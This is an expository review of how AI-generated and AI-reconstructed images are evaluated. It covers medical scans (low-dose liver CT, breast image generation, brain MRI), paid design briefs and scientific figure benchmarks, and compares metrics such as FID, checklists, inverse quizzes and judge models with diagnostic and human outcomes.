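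Unlike the Hotelling observer, a radiologist doesn't usually know where a lesion will be or exactly what it will look like, and may not combine pixels in the best way. The observer's formula uses only covariances, so generated images can give the right SNR and still show impossible anatomy. In *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2 on simulated breast tissue and ultrasound images with known statistics. The GAN's images looked realistic and matched several basic statistics of single pixels and pairs of pixels, but several properties of individual images were wrong.

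### Better-looking liver scans with fewer lesions found

Observer models are easier to use than human readers, but some studies have tested readers directly. Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, scanned 51 people whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. Each person had two CT scans in the same breath hold, one at the standard X-ray dose and one at about a third of it. The researchers reconstructed the standard scan by a conventional method and the low-dose scan with a neural network. Three radiologists then looked for lesions and rated image quality. The average ratings and total detections below come from Delfino and colleagues, who use the study as their main clinical example.

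| Measure | Standard dose, conventional method | Low dose, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio of metastases | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Lesions found | 159 of 161 | 136 of 161 |
| Lesions of 0.5 cm or less found | 63 of 65 | 47 of 65 |
| Lesions correctly characterised | 129 of 161 | 108 of 161 |

The radiologists rated the low-dose images higher overall, but they found 23 fewer lesions in them and were less confident about lesions. Of the 23 missed lesions, 16 were no more than half a centimetre across. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the network preserved the detection of larger lesions, although the totals imply that readers found 89 of the 96 larger lesions instead of all 96.

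The two sets of scans differed in dose as well as in reconstruction method, so the study can't show which caused the loss. Other evidence points to the dose. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, had already found that a modest reduction in dose made liver metastases harder to evaluate, and that iterative reconstruction, an older way of reducing noise, didn't make up for the lower dose.

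Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, separated the effects of dose and reconstruction method. They scanned 44 people at three doses and reconstructed every scan both iteratively and with a neural network. Two radiologists, who didn't know the dose or the method, looked for 348 lesions of up to 2 cm. A lesion counted as found if either radiologist marked it.

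| Dose | Found with iterative reconstruction | Found with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 289 | 289 |
| About 54% of standard | 222 | 227 |
| About 36% of standard | 201 | 205 |

At any given dose, the method made almost no difference to detection, even though the network's images had 40% less noise on average and a 67% higher contrast-to-noise ratio. Lowering the dose reduced detection substantially, but some of that drop may have occurred because the low-dose scans came slightly later, when the injected dye had begun to fade from the liver. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (2024), which compared reconstructions of the same scans, reported a more favourable result for the networks. One of its two readers found more metastases with a network at a high-strength setting.

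The liver study is therefore weak evidence that neural networks remove lesions. It is better evidence about whether hospitals should lower the dose and rely on a network to clean up the images. A hospital that decided by quality ratings or contrast-to-noise ratios would have lowered the dose, and its radiologists would have missed more small tumours.

The two-pixel example helps explain how the contrast-to-noise ratio can rise without lesions becoming easier to find. Suppose the noise in the two pixels is independent, with a variance of 1, and the lesion again adds 1 to each. Each pixel has a contrast-to-noise ratio of 1, and the SNR of the Hotelling observer is 1.41. A smoothing filter then replaces each pixel with three quarters of its own value plus a quarter of its neighbour's. The lesion still adds 1 to each pixel, but the noise variance falls to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the contrast-to-noise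 ratio rises to 1.26. The filter doesn't change the total of the two pixels, and the SNR stays at 1.41. Each pixel is less noisy, but the noise in the two pixels is now correlated. A neural network does something more complicated than this filter. A smoother image may also still be quicker or more pleasant to read.

### Filling the gaps with normal anatomy

Lower noise is fairly harmless if readers can still tell when a scan contains too little information. But a network can produce a clean image even when much of the data is missing. Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain MRI scan, and it vanished at the eightfold speed-up, where the scanner collects only about an eighth of the usual data. The network filled the gaps with what was likely based on its training scans, and the result was a clean image of a normal brain.

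A network can supply general knowledge of anatomy but no new facts about the patient. It can also add things that aren't there. Delfino and colleagues cite the case of a 30-year-old man whose hip scan, after reconstruction by a neural network, appeared to show cartilage damage he didn't have.

Networks that generate or enhance medical images can lose small lesions, partly because of how they are trained. Developers often train them to minimise an overall error, such as the average squared difference between pixels. A lesion of 20 pixels takes up 0.03% of a 256-by-256 image, so losing it barely increases the error.

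The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. It authorises many imaging devices for general diagnostic use based on laboratory measurements and overall judgements of image quality. Manufacturers don't usually have to show how well radiologists perform a particular task with the images, although they can submit such evidence to support a more specific claim. A hospital therefore can't assume that anyone has tested an authorised product on small liver lesions.

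### The perception-distortion trade-off

Networks trained to minimise error tend to produce blurred images, and developers can make the images look more natural by accepting larger errors. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a better measure of error would not remove this conflict.

They consider an original image X, a degraded version Y, such as a noisy or incomplete scan, and a reconstruction X̂ that a program makes from Y alone. Distortion is the average difference between original and reconstruction, E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ can be any measure that is never negative and is zero for identical images. What they call perceptual quality is a kind of distribution realism, which they measure by d(p_X, p_X̂), the distance between the distributions of real images and reconstructions. If this distance is total variation, a common choice, the best possible judge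 in a "real or generated?" test answers correctly with probability ½ + d/2, and so can only guess when d is zero.

P(D) is the smallest d that any program can reach while keeping its distortion at or below D. The proof has several parts:

- **P(D) never rises as D increases.** This follows almost directly from the definition, because a looser limit on distortion leaves more programs to choose from.
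- **Minimising distortion doesn't reliably produce a realistic distribution.** If Y leaves some doubt about X and a single program has the lowest distortion, its output may match the distribution of real images in one setting. But an arbitrarily small change in the mix of images and damage can break the match. If several programs tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them doesn't match.
- **The trade-off is steepest at the extremes.** This part requires d to be convex, meaning that mixing two distributions never gives a larger distance than the average of their separate distances. Most common distances qualify. A program that is already very accurate must then give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy.
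- **For squared error, perfect realism costs at most a doubling of the lowest possible error.** A program can achieve it by picking at random among the originals that could have produced Y, in proportion to their probability.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge small photographs, using six measures of distortion. Whichever measure was used, no program combined the lowest distortion with the best realism, and near the limit, programs with less distortion were also less realistic. The trade-off disappears if the degraded image determines the original exactly. It doesn't apply to images made from a text prompt, because such images have no original to distort.

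The theorem doesn't involve a task, so it doesn't show which reconstruction a radiologist should use. In a hypothetical example, one pixel of a scan is 1 if the patient has a lesion and 0 otherwise. Of 100 patients, 20 have suspicious scanner data, and half of these have a lesion. The other 80 have unsuspicious data, and a tenth of them have a lesion, which makes 18 lesions in all.

The program with the lowest squared error shows the probability of a lesion as a shade of grey, 0.5 for the suspicious patients and 0.1 for the rest. A second program achieves perfect realism by drawing a lesion at random with those same probabilities. The table gives the average results if the radiologist flags every patient with the darker grey in the first program's images and every patient with a visible lesion in the second program's images.

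| Program | Mean squared error | Realistic distribution | Lesions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 0.122 | No | 10 of 18 | 10 |
| Perfect realism | 0.244 | Yes | 5.8 of 18 | 12.2 |

The program that makes realistic images shows the right number of lesions but puts most of them in the wrong patients. Its images also lose the distinction between suspicious and unsuspicious data, which the grey images preserve.

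Blau and Michaeli suggest that medical imaging may need low distortion more than realism, and this example is consistent with that. But low distortion doesn't guarantee a useful image either, as the lost brain lesion shows. A photographic negative of a scan has high distortion and looks nothing like a normal scan, yet every lesion remains visible to a reader used to negatives.

### A competition to generate breast images

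In 2023, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) held a competition for programs that generate medical images from scratch. Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues (2024) describe how they ran it in *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling*. They gave entrants about 108,000 images of slices through virtual breasts, produced by software that had already been used in a simulated clinical trial. The images showed four tissues and four breast types. Because the organisers had made the images themselves, they knew what a correct one should contain.

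Twelve entrants took part, and each one's program produced 10,000 images. The organisers excluded three whose images had an FID above 30, one of which had also copied training images. They ranked the other nine in four steps:

1. They calculated more than 3,000 features of each image, covering texture, the shapes of tissue regions, the ratio of fatty to glandular tissue, and the branching of ligaments.
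2. They reduced these to the ten combinations that accounted for most of the variation among the training images.
3. They measured the distances between random pairs of training images, and between training images and generated ones.
4. They compared the two collections of distances. The more alike these were, the higher the entrant ranked.

The final order had little to do with the order by FID. It also depended on which features the organisers looked at, as the ranks of four of the nine entrants show:

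| Entrant | Overall | Texture | Fatty-to-glandular ratio | Shape | Ligaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D9 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| K7 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| C2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| J5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Someone who needed realistic texture would choose K7's program over the winner's, and someone studying breast density might choose C2's.

None of the nine programs drew ligaments correctly. The winning program's images had sharp breaks, and two other programs drew nearly the same ligaments in every image. Two programs produced about half their images upside down, probably because the entrants had rotated or flipped training images to add variety.

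Generated images could have serious errors even when each breast type appeared in the correct proportion. A separate classifier labeled 10% of K7's images as the fatty type, which matched the target. But those images' coverage of the real fatty images was 0.0, so they lacked the range of features found in real ones.

This is good evidence that generators with an acceptable FID can make anatomical mistakes, since anyone can check whether a ligament is broken. It is weaker evidence that the organisers' ranking is better than FID's, because nobody performed a diagnostic task with the images and the ranking still measures closeness to a reference set, though with more relevant features. The organisers don't claim that their features are enough for diagnosis, and they warn against applying the same list to other kinds of image. Using FID to exclude the worst entrants removed obviously wrong images,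 as the organisers intended, but it also narrowed the range of scores, which tends to weaken any correlation.

### Blurred tumours that the metrics missed

Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested how scores respond to deliberate errors. In real brain MRI scans, they blurred only the edges of tumours, which surgeons and radiotherapists need to locate precisely. In another test, they changed the pattern of brightness inside the tumour. FID, KID, precision, recall and nearly all the other metrics they tried barely changed, however strong the alteration.

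An existing network marked the tumour in each image, and a second network predicted the Dice coefficient of the result as a measure of the image's usefulness. The predicted score was 0.948 for the original scans. It fell to 0.932, 0.893 and 0.845 as the blur increased, and to 0.881 with the strongest change in brightness.

The second network was necessary for generated images because the true edge of an invented tumour is unknown. The altered scans had known tumour outlines, so Deo and colleagues could have measured the actual Dice coefficient there, but the fall they reported is only a prediction. It was consistent across both kinds of alteration.

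They then applied the same method to generated images of blood vessels in the brain. A diffusion model had a predicted score of 0.91, a variational autoencoder (an older design that learns to compress and rebuild images) had 0.86, and a GAN had 0.67. On several distance metrics, however, the GAN did better than the autoencoder, so anyone using those metrics to choose between the two would have picked the model whose vessels were harder to mark.

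The segmentation score was insensitive to some changes too. The table shows how it responded to three other changes in the vessel experiments. Deo and colleagues made the first two to sets of vessel scans and the third to ordinary MRI scans of the brain.

| Change to the images | Distance metrics such as FID | Predicted segmentation score (originally 0.907) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing 45% with copies of training images | Improved | 0.909 |
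| Removing everyone who lacks a particular artery, a fifth of the set | Improved | 0.904 |
| Changing the contrast between grey and white matter in an impossible way | Worsened | 0.908 |

Only the distance metrics responded to the impossible contrast. For the other two changes, these metrics moved in a misleading direction and the segmentation score hardly moved. An unchanged segmentation score can be correct for marking vessels, because a program can mark them just as well on a copied scan. But hospitals also hope to protect patients' privacy by sharing generated scans in place of real ones, and copies would defeat that purpose. A program trained on the set without the rare anatomy might fail on patients who have it.

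### Should the features come from medical images?

FID might miss anatomical errors because Inception-v3 learned from photographs of everyday objects. Several research groups have tried to address this by using a network trained on medical images instead. One dataset for training such networks is RadImageNet, which contains 1.35 million annotated CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

Woodland, Castelo and colleagues found in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2024) that this remedy could make the problem worse. They trained 16 versions of StyleGAN2, one for each combination of four kinds of scan and four training methods. They calculated Fréchet distances with seven networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet. For each generator, five specialists with medical degrees tried to tell ten real images from ten generated ones and rated the realism of each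 image from 1 to 3.

The rankings from the ImageNet networks mostly matched one another and those of the experts. For chest X-rays, these networks ranked the four generators in the same order as three radiologists did. The rankings from the RadImageNet networks often differed from one another. For liver CT scans, these networks ranked one generator among the worst, although the specialists had judged its images the most realistic. RadImageNet contains many CT scans, so a lack of them in the training data can't easily explain the result.

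The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. Woodland and colleagues describe one ImageNet network, SwAV, as significantly correlated with the experts' ratings, but the correlation of 0.475 had a p-value of 0.064, above the 0.05 threshold they had set for correlations. Each specialist also saw only ten generated images per generator. The consistency of the rankings is more persuasive than this correlation.

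Even a strong correlation with realism ratings would not show that realism is the right thing to measure. Wolfe's radiologists rejected brain scans in which they could detect strokes, and those in the liver study preferred scans in which they found fewer lesions. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease focus too much on small regions to be suitable for evaluating a whole image. That would be a flaw in a measure of overall realism but could be an advantage if the images were for finding small lesions. They didn't test any diagnostic task, so their results can't show which features would predict diagnostic success.

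In the comparison of brain tumour scans, the specialists found one generator's images as realistic as real scans. Yet all four RadImageNet networks placed those images at least ten times as far from real scans as the images from a generator trained by the basic method, and five of the seven ImageNet networks also placed them farther away. The networks may have picked up an irrelevant difference, or the specialists may have overlooked a real fault. The realism ratings can't settle which explanation is right, because their own accuracy is in question.

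Later work has not resolved the dispute. Deo and colleagues used Inception features because of evidence that they are more stable, but describe the choice of network as unsettled and note that DINOv2 remains largely untested on medical images. These were the features that failed to detect the blurred tumours. In the retinal study by Wu and colleagues, which did measure task results, features from a network trained on retinal images predicted those results no better than features from one trained on ImageNet.

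## Commissioned designs and scientific figures

A client who commissions an image gives the designer a brief and then decides whether the result meets it. The client can reject an otherwise handsome poster over one wrong detail, such as a misspelt company name. Likewise, one reversed arrow in a scientific figure can make a correct explanation false.

### Would a client pay for it?

Hopkins and colleagues asked professionals how usable an image looked, whereas Ji and colleagues asked whether it would earn its fee. They collected 1,070 jobs, worth $295,000 in total, that clients had posted on two Chinese freelance websites between 2018 and 2025. The jobs covered portraits (such as retouched identity photographs), product work (such as logos and packaging) and digital work (such as web banners and illustrations). Sixteen models attempted the jobs and produced about 33,000 images. For each accepted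 image, a model "earned" the job's price divided by the number of images the client had ordered.

Two trained annotators judged whether each image deserved payment, and a third settled any disagreement. The clients never saw the images. In a sample of 2,000 images, the first two annotators agreed 67.92% of the time. The models' acceptance rates average about 31%, and two people who each accepted 31% of images at random would agree about 57% of the time. The earnings are therefore a rough estimate of what clients would have paid.

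The table shows the share of the available money that five of the models earned, and the share of jobs they completed.

| Model | All jobs | Portraits | Products | Digital | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Banana-Pro | 82.7% | 25.5% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 50.3% | 48.3% | 56.4% | 43.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-Image-1-Mini | 38.3% | 1.1% | 59.8% | 18.8% | 32.4% |
| Kling-v2 | 32.6% | 64.0% | 26.8% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
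| Qwen-Image | 25.6% | 11.3% | 21.5% | 31.8% | 25.0% |

Google's Gemini-Banana-Pro, better known as Nano Banana Pro, earned by far the most overall but did worse on portraits than Kling-v2 or GPT-Image-1. Its total hardly reflects this weakness because portraits made up a quarter of the jobs but only 5% of the money. The average portrait paid $56, compared with $327 for the average product job. Total earnings are therefore a poor guide for a portrait studio choosing a model. The order of the models also depends on whether they are ranked by earnings or by jobs completed, since GPT-Image-1-Mini earned more than Kling-v2 but completed fewer jobs.

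### Three scores and a payment predictor

Ji and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-5-mini, give the images up to three scores from 0 to 5:

- **Requirements met** is five times the share of the brief's requirements that the work satisfies.
- **Visual execution** covers sharpness, composition, colour and the legibility of any lettering, whatever the brief asked for.
- **Consistency** applies only when the client wants an existing image edited or orders several images. An edit should leave the rest of the picture alone, and a set should share a style.

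The first score is an average, so it treats every requirement as equally important. One client wanted a poster for a car headrest, and the list drawn from the brief has six requirements. A poster that met five of them would score 4.2 out of 5, even if the missing one was the product's slogan. The list can also be wrong. This client had written that festive decorations "can be appropriately added", but the list requires them, so a poster could lose marks for leaving them out.

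Images with higher combined scores were more likely to earn payment. By all three statistics that Ji and colleagues calculated, their scores matched the payment labels better than seven existing automatic metrics did. The comparison somewhat favoured their scores, because the jobs included both generating images from text and editing images, and four of the seven metrics were designed for only one of these tasks.

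They then trained a vision-language model to predict payment from the brief, the image and its own estimates of the three scores. It was correct for 82.00% of images from jobs not used in training, compared with 72.12% before training. If the test images had the usual acceptance rate, a program that rejected everything would be correct about 69% of the time, so the untrained model was only slightly better than that. The trained model came close to the accuracy of a human annotator. Each of the first two annotators matched the final label whenever they agreed with each other and, on average, half the time when they disagreed, which comes to about 84%.

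The predictor reproduces the annotators' decisions well, but the study can't show how accurately the annotators predicted what the clients would decide. A real client might also have asked for a small correction instead of refusing the image, and a yes-or-no label can't record that request.

### Generated designs and award winners

Many briefs leave the appearance open, so an image can meet every stated requirement and still be a dull design. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared generated designs with 403 award-winning works. These were 100 posters from the competition 100 Beste Plakate 2025 and 303 designs of many kinds from the 2026 Art Directors Club (ADC) awards.

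A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote a short brief from each winning design, giving its subject and purpose but generally not its look. One brief asked for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and making clear that swimmers needed a ticket. Six image models each produced a design from every brief. GPT-6.1 Sol then gave the generated designs and the winning works separate scores for theme, originality, organisation, aesthetic expression and finish, without information about which had won an award.

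All six models scored lower on originality than the award winners in both collections. For posters, the winners averaged 77.2 out of 100, the model ArtArk 71.4, and the other five between 61.5 and 65.4. But all six scored higher than the winning posters on visual organisation, where the winners averaged 70.1 and the models between 75.9 and 82.9.

ArtArk was the only model to score higher overall than the winners, with 79.6 to their 78.3 for posters and 80.7 to their 80.3 for the ADC works. It shares its name with the online account that hosts the benchmark's code. Its lead depends on the weight given to originality, which is 30% of the overall score. ArtArk would fall behind if that weight rose above 43.3% for posters or 35.7% for the ADC works.

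The overall scores are weak evidence that any model designs as well as the winners. No designer rated the images, and the winning designers worked from the original commissions, which may have included requirements missing from the reconstructed briefs. For the ADC works, the judge model was given only the first picture on the award page, which could be a detail or a film still. It scored the winning swimming poster 67.0 and ArtArk's version 82.5, so its standards evidently differ from the jury's. The originality gap is more convincing because it appeared for every model in both collections, but it still depends on one judge model, which might have recognised some of the published works.

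Originality may not be a client's main need, either. The parade's organisers presumably wanted people to buy tickets and come, and a clear, conventional poster might do that better than a striking one. Counting ticket sales would test this, but scoring the posters' appearance would not.

### What makes a scientific figure correct

A scientific figure has a more definite purpose, which is to give readers a true account of how something works. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) describes several requirements for this. Labels must be legible and correctly spelled. The figure must show the right relations between its parts, so if one molecule suppresses another, an arrow that means "activates" is an error. Readers also expect the conventions of their field, such as a line ending in a bar for suppression and a double layer for a cell membrane.

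Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SciIR*, add scientific laws to the list. A drawing of a molecule can have tidy labels and still give an atom more bonds than it can form. When Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Image Synthesis*, had Nano Banana Pro plot y = x ln x, it drew a smooth, plausible curve that crossed the horizontal axis and turned in the wrong places. The real curve has its lowest point at x = 1/e (about 0.37) and crosses the axis at x = 1, so a student who read these values from the drawing would get them wrong.

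Many different drawings can meet all these conditions. A cell, for example, may be on the left or the right, and in any colour that doesn't mislead. Similarity to one reference figure is therefore a poor test of correctness. Several benchmarks from 2026 check individual facts instead.

### Checking a figure piece by piece

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) introduces FEPBench, a benchmark of 1,300 illustrations from scientific journals. Experts wrote a prompt for each one and corrected a list of its objects, labels, relations and layout features. A judge model compares each generated figure with the list.

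The score for a relation is

m = s × (½k + ½d),

where s is 1 if the figure shows the relation and 0 if not, k is 1 if the relation is of the right kind, and d is 1 if it points the right way. A relation that the judge model counts as present but reversed gets half marks. A correctly spelled, readable label on the wrong object also gets half.

The table gives average scores, out of 100, for things the prompt required. "Supported content" is the share of generated objects, labels and relations that match something in the prompt or the original figure.

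| Model | Objects | Labels | Relations | Layout | Supported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 80.9 | 38.9 | 57.3 | 88.6 | 70.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 77.2 | 33.3 | 54.1 | 87.0 | 73.3 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 50.5 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 75.1 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 64.1 | 74.7 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 72.4 | 28.9 | 42.4 | 68.6 | 65.5 |

Even GPT Image 2 got less than 40% of the marks for labels. The models were much better at drawing the right objects than at naming or connecting them correctly. This fits Abdoli and colleagues' explanation of why lettering is hard for image generators.

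The last column is harder to interpret. The benchmark counts a label the generator adds as unsupported if it is in neither the prompt nor the original figure, even if it is true and helpful. The benchmark also gives credit for details that the original figure includes but the prompt doesn't mention, and no model scored above 33.4 out of 100 on these. Some of the shortfall must come from models illustrating the same idea in a different but reasonable way.

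Three experts scored 1,080 of the generated figures by the same rules, and their rankings correlated with those of the judge model, GPT-5.4, at 0.84 to 0.89. The judge model therefore applies the rules much as experts would. This agreement doesn't show whether the rules give enough weight to a serious mistake, because the experts also had to give half marks where the rules called for them.

### When one failure fails the figure

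Ma and colleagues use a stricter rule in their benchmark, SciIR-Bench. Each of its 800 prompts has a checklist covering text and at least two of three scientific categories: structure, process and law. A figure passes a category only if it passes every check in it. This is closer to how a journal editor might judge a figure, but it makes the result depend heavily on the number of checks. If a generator gets each label right 90% of the time, independently, a figure with four labels passes 66% of the time and one with 20 labels passes only 12% of the time.

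Nano Banana Pro scored 95% overall, compared with 62% for GPT-Image-1, 55% for Seedream 4.5 and 35% for Qwen-Image-2512. Also, 90% of Nano Banana Pro's figures passed every text check, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 33.3 out of 100 for labels on FEPBench, where the rules are more lenient.

Simpler figures probably account for part of the difference. Ma and colleagues split figures into single panels and kept only the text that had to appear, whereas the FEPBench prompts required between 12 and 22 labels on average, depending on the subject and layout. The choice of judge may also matter, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the SciIR-Bench checks and graded the figures, and Nano Banana Pro is an image generator from the same model family. If both models learned the same error about a chemical structure, Nano Banana Pro could draw it and Gemini-3-Pro could mark it correct.

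Ma and colleagues compared the checklist with expert ratings of 200 cases and found a correlation of 0.69. The best of three existing metrics correlated at 0.46, and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt in CLIP's feature space, at 0.35. Fact-by-fact checking is clearly better than a general comparison of image and text, even though the 95% figure may be too high.

### The inverse quiz

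Lin and colleagues test a figure by using it to answer questions. Normally a teacher gives students a figure and marks their answers. In the inverse quiz, a model answers the questions, and the answers determine the figure's mark. It works as follows:

1. Gemini-3-Flash reads the description of a scientific problem and writes questions about it, each covering one fact that the figure should show, such as a value or a geometric relation.
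2. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, tries each question four times without any image. The researchers discard questions that it gets right every time, because answering them doesn't require the figure.
3. Experts review the remaining questions.
4. An image generator draws the figure from the description.
5. Gemini-3-Flash answers the questions by looking at the figure, which passes only if every answer is right.

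The table shows the pass rates alongside FID scores, which Lin and colleagues calculated on a separate subset of problems that had human-made figures. In the last row, a language model wrote a program that drew the figure.

| Source of the figure | Inverse quiz passed | FID (lower is closer to real figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 38.9% | 120.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 43.0% | 77.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 63.5% | 112.5 |
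| Nano Banana Pro | 73.4% | 87.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro writing code | 77.9% | 107.7 |

GPT-Image-1.5 passed far more often than GPT-Image-1 and did better in all five subject areas that Lin and colleagues reported separately, but its FID was much worse. They attribute GPT-Image-1's good FID to its concise textbook style. A generator can evidently imitate the look of a textbook without getting the facts right. Someone who chose between the two models by FID would have picked the one whose figures more often lacked the necessary information.

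Ten annotators with scientific training compared figures for 500 problems, and their ranking of the models closely matched the quiz's. But the quiz can't detect an error that no question covers, and the second step keeps some questions that a model can often guess. A question that GPT-5-nano could answer correctly 75% of the time without the figure would still have a 68% chance of being kept.

Lin and colleagues also tested the figures in practice by using them to train a vision-language model to solve problems. The model's average accuracy on two mathematics tests was 58.1% after training on Nano Banana Pro's figures and 57.1% after training on Qwen-Image's. Nano Banana Pro's figures had scored about 35 points higher on the quiz, but their advantage as training data was only one point.

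### Good-looking diagrams and complete ones

Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AIBench*, applied the same idea to diagrams of methods in AI research. They wrote 5,704 multiple-choice questions about 300 papers, with help from language models and human reviewers. A generator draws each diagram from the paper's description of its method. A vision-language model answers the questions from the diagram alone, and each correct answer counts separately. The network from the *UniPercept* paper scores visual appeal.

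| Source of the diagram | Parts | Connections | Stages | Overall purpose | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 66.2 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 77.6 | 57.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 87.8 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash writing code | 87.5 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 92.0 | 43.1 |
| Original figures from the papers | 82.7 | 58.0 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 51.1 |

GPT-Image-1.5 made the most attractive diagrams of the four, but they were correct on only about half of the questions about connections. The diagrams drawn by code were the least attractive but scored best on connections. When people ranked five sets of diagrams by looks, they also put GPT-Image-1.5's first and put FLUX.2's last. The preference model PickScore gave FLUX.2's diagrams its highest score, so it failed to predict even which diagrams people preferred.

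Nano Banana Pro's diagrams also scored higher than the papers' own figures on all four kinds of question. Liao and colleagues suggest that human authors leave out parts that readers in their field will take for granted. If so, the questions measure completeness more than good explanation. A diagram that crams in every component could contain the answers to all of them and still leave a busy reader unable to find the main idea.

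### Scoring one invented figure

Suppose a teacher asks for a textbook-style diagram of how insulin lowers blood sugar, with a labelled pancreas, blood vessel and muscle cell joined by arrows. The pancreas releases insulin into the blood, the insulin acts on the muscle cell, and glucose then moves from the blood into the cell.

Figure A is beautifully drawn and has every label, but its last arrow wrongly shows glucose moving out of the cell into the blood. Figure B looks like a hurried sketch and is missing the label for the blood vessel, but all its arrows are right.

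| Score | Figure A | Figure B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal, average of five raters out of 5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Prompt adherence, requests met | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Correctness with partial credit, out of 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Every check on the process passed | No | Yes |

The eight requests are three objects, a label for each, the arrows and the textbook style. Figure A meets them all because the teacher never specified which way the glucose should move. Figure B lacks one label and the textbook style.

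The third row follows FEPBench's rules for required content, averaging the scores for objects, labels, relations and layout. Figure A gets full marks for everything except relations, where the reversed arrow earns half a mark and the average is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Its total is (1 + 1 + 0.83 + 1)/4 = 0.96. Figure B loses a third of the marks for labels, so its total is (1 + 0.67 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.92. Figure A shows the process backwards, yet it scores higher than Figure B on the first three measures and lower only on the strict check of the process.

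The inverse quiz might miss the error. A question about which way the glucose moves would expose it, but GPT-5-nano could probably answer correctly without a figure, so the researchers would discard it. The quiz works better for details that nobody could know in advance, such as the lengths of the sides of a particular triangle. A direct test of the teacher's diagram would be to show each version to students who haven't studied insulin and ask them where the glucose goes.

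## Vision-language models as judges of images

Testing every diagram on students takes time, so researchers often have a vision-language model grade the images instead. This judge model is a network that takes in images and text and answers in words. Before judge models, researchers used several simpler methods to check whether an image matched its prompt. The prompt "three red cups left of a blue plate" shows how these methods differ.

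### CLIPScore: one similarity number

CLIPScore uses CLIP to turn the prompt into a list of numbers, t, and the image into another list of the same length, v. The score is their cosine similarity:

cos(t, v) = t·v / (‖t‖ ‖v‖).

A higher CLIPScore means a closer match, but it doesn't show what is missing from the image. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, add that CLIPScore treats a prompt as a "bag of words", so it captures relations between the words poorly. "Three red cups left of a blue plate" and "three blue cups left of a red plate" contain exactly the same words. A score that ignored word order completely would give any image the same mark for both prompts, so a picture with the colours swapped would score as well as the correct one.

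### GenEval: detecting the objects

*GenEval* (2023) replaced the single number with separate checks. Its own 553 prompts are simpler than the cup prompt, but the same checks would work as follows:

1. A detector trained on the COCO photographs finds the objects and draws a box around each. COCO's categories include cups but not plates, so this example assumes a detector that also recognises plates.
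2. The program counts the cups.
3. CLIP identifies the colour of each object after the program has masked the background in its box.
4. The program compares the boxes' coordinates to check that the cups are to the left of the plate.

The program passes or fails the image and reports a reason, such as "two cups found". An image with swapped colours now fails, but a cup with a melted handle passes if the detector still recognises it as a cup.

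The program can also fail correct images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the program masks the background badly when an object has a hole in it. For example, the colour of a tablecloth seen through a cup's handle could affect the result. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap too much.

When GenEval came out, it matched human judgements on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues retested it with newer generators, using three annotators per image. The table shows the percentage of images that passed.

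| Generator | Passed by GenEval | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

People ranked Gemini first of these five, but GenEval ranked it third. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval's detector learned from photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people, and newer generators draw tables differently. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. When GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked incorrect, it judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes, and because it examined only images that GenEval had rejected, the audit can't show how many bad images GenEval passes.

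### TIFA and VQAScore: asking about the image

In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match. For the cup prompt, the questions might be whether there are cups, how many there are, what colour they are, whether there is a plate, what colour it is, and whether the cups are to its left. An image that is correct except for having only two cups would score 5/6, or 0.83.

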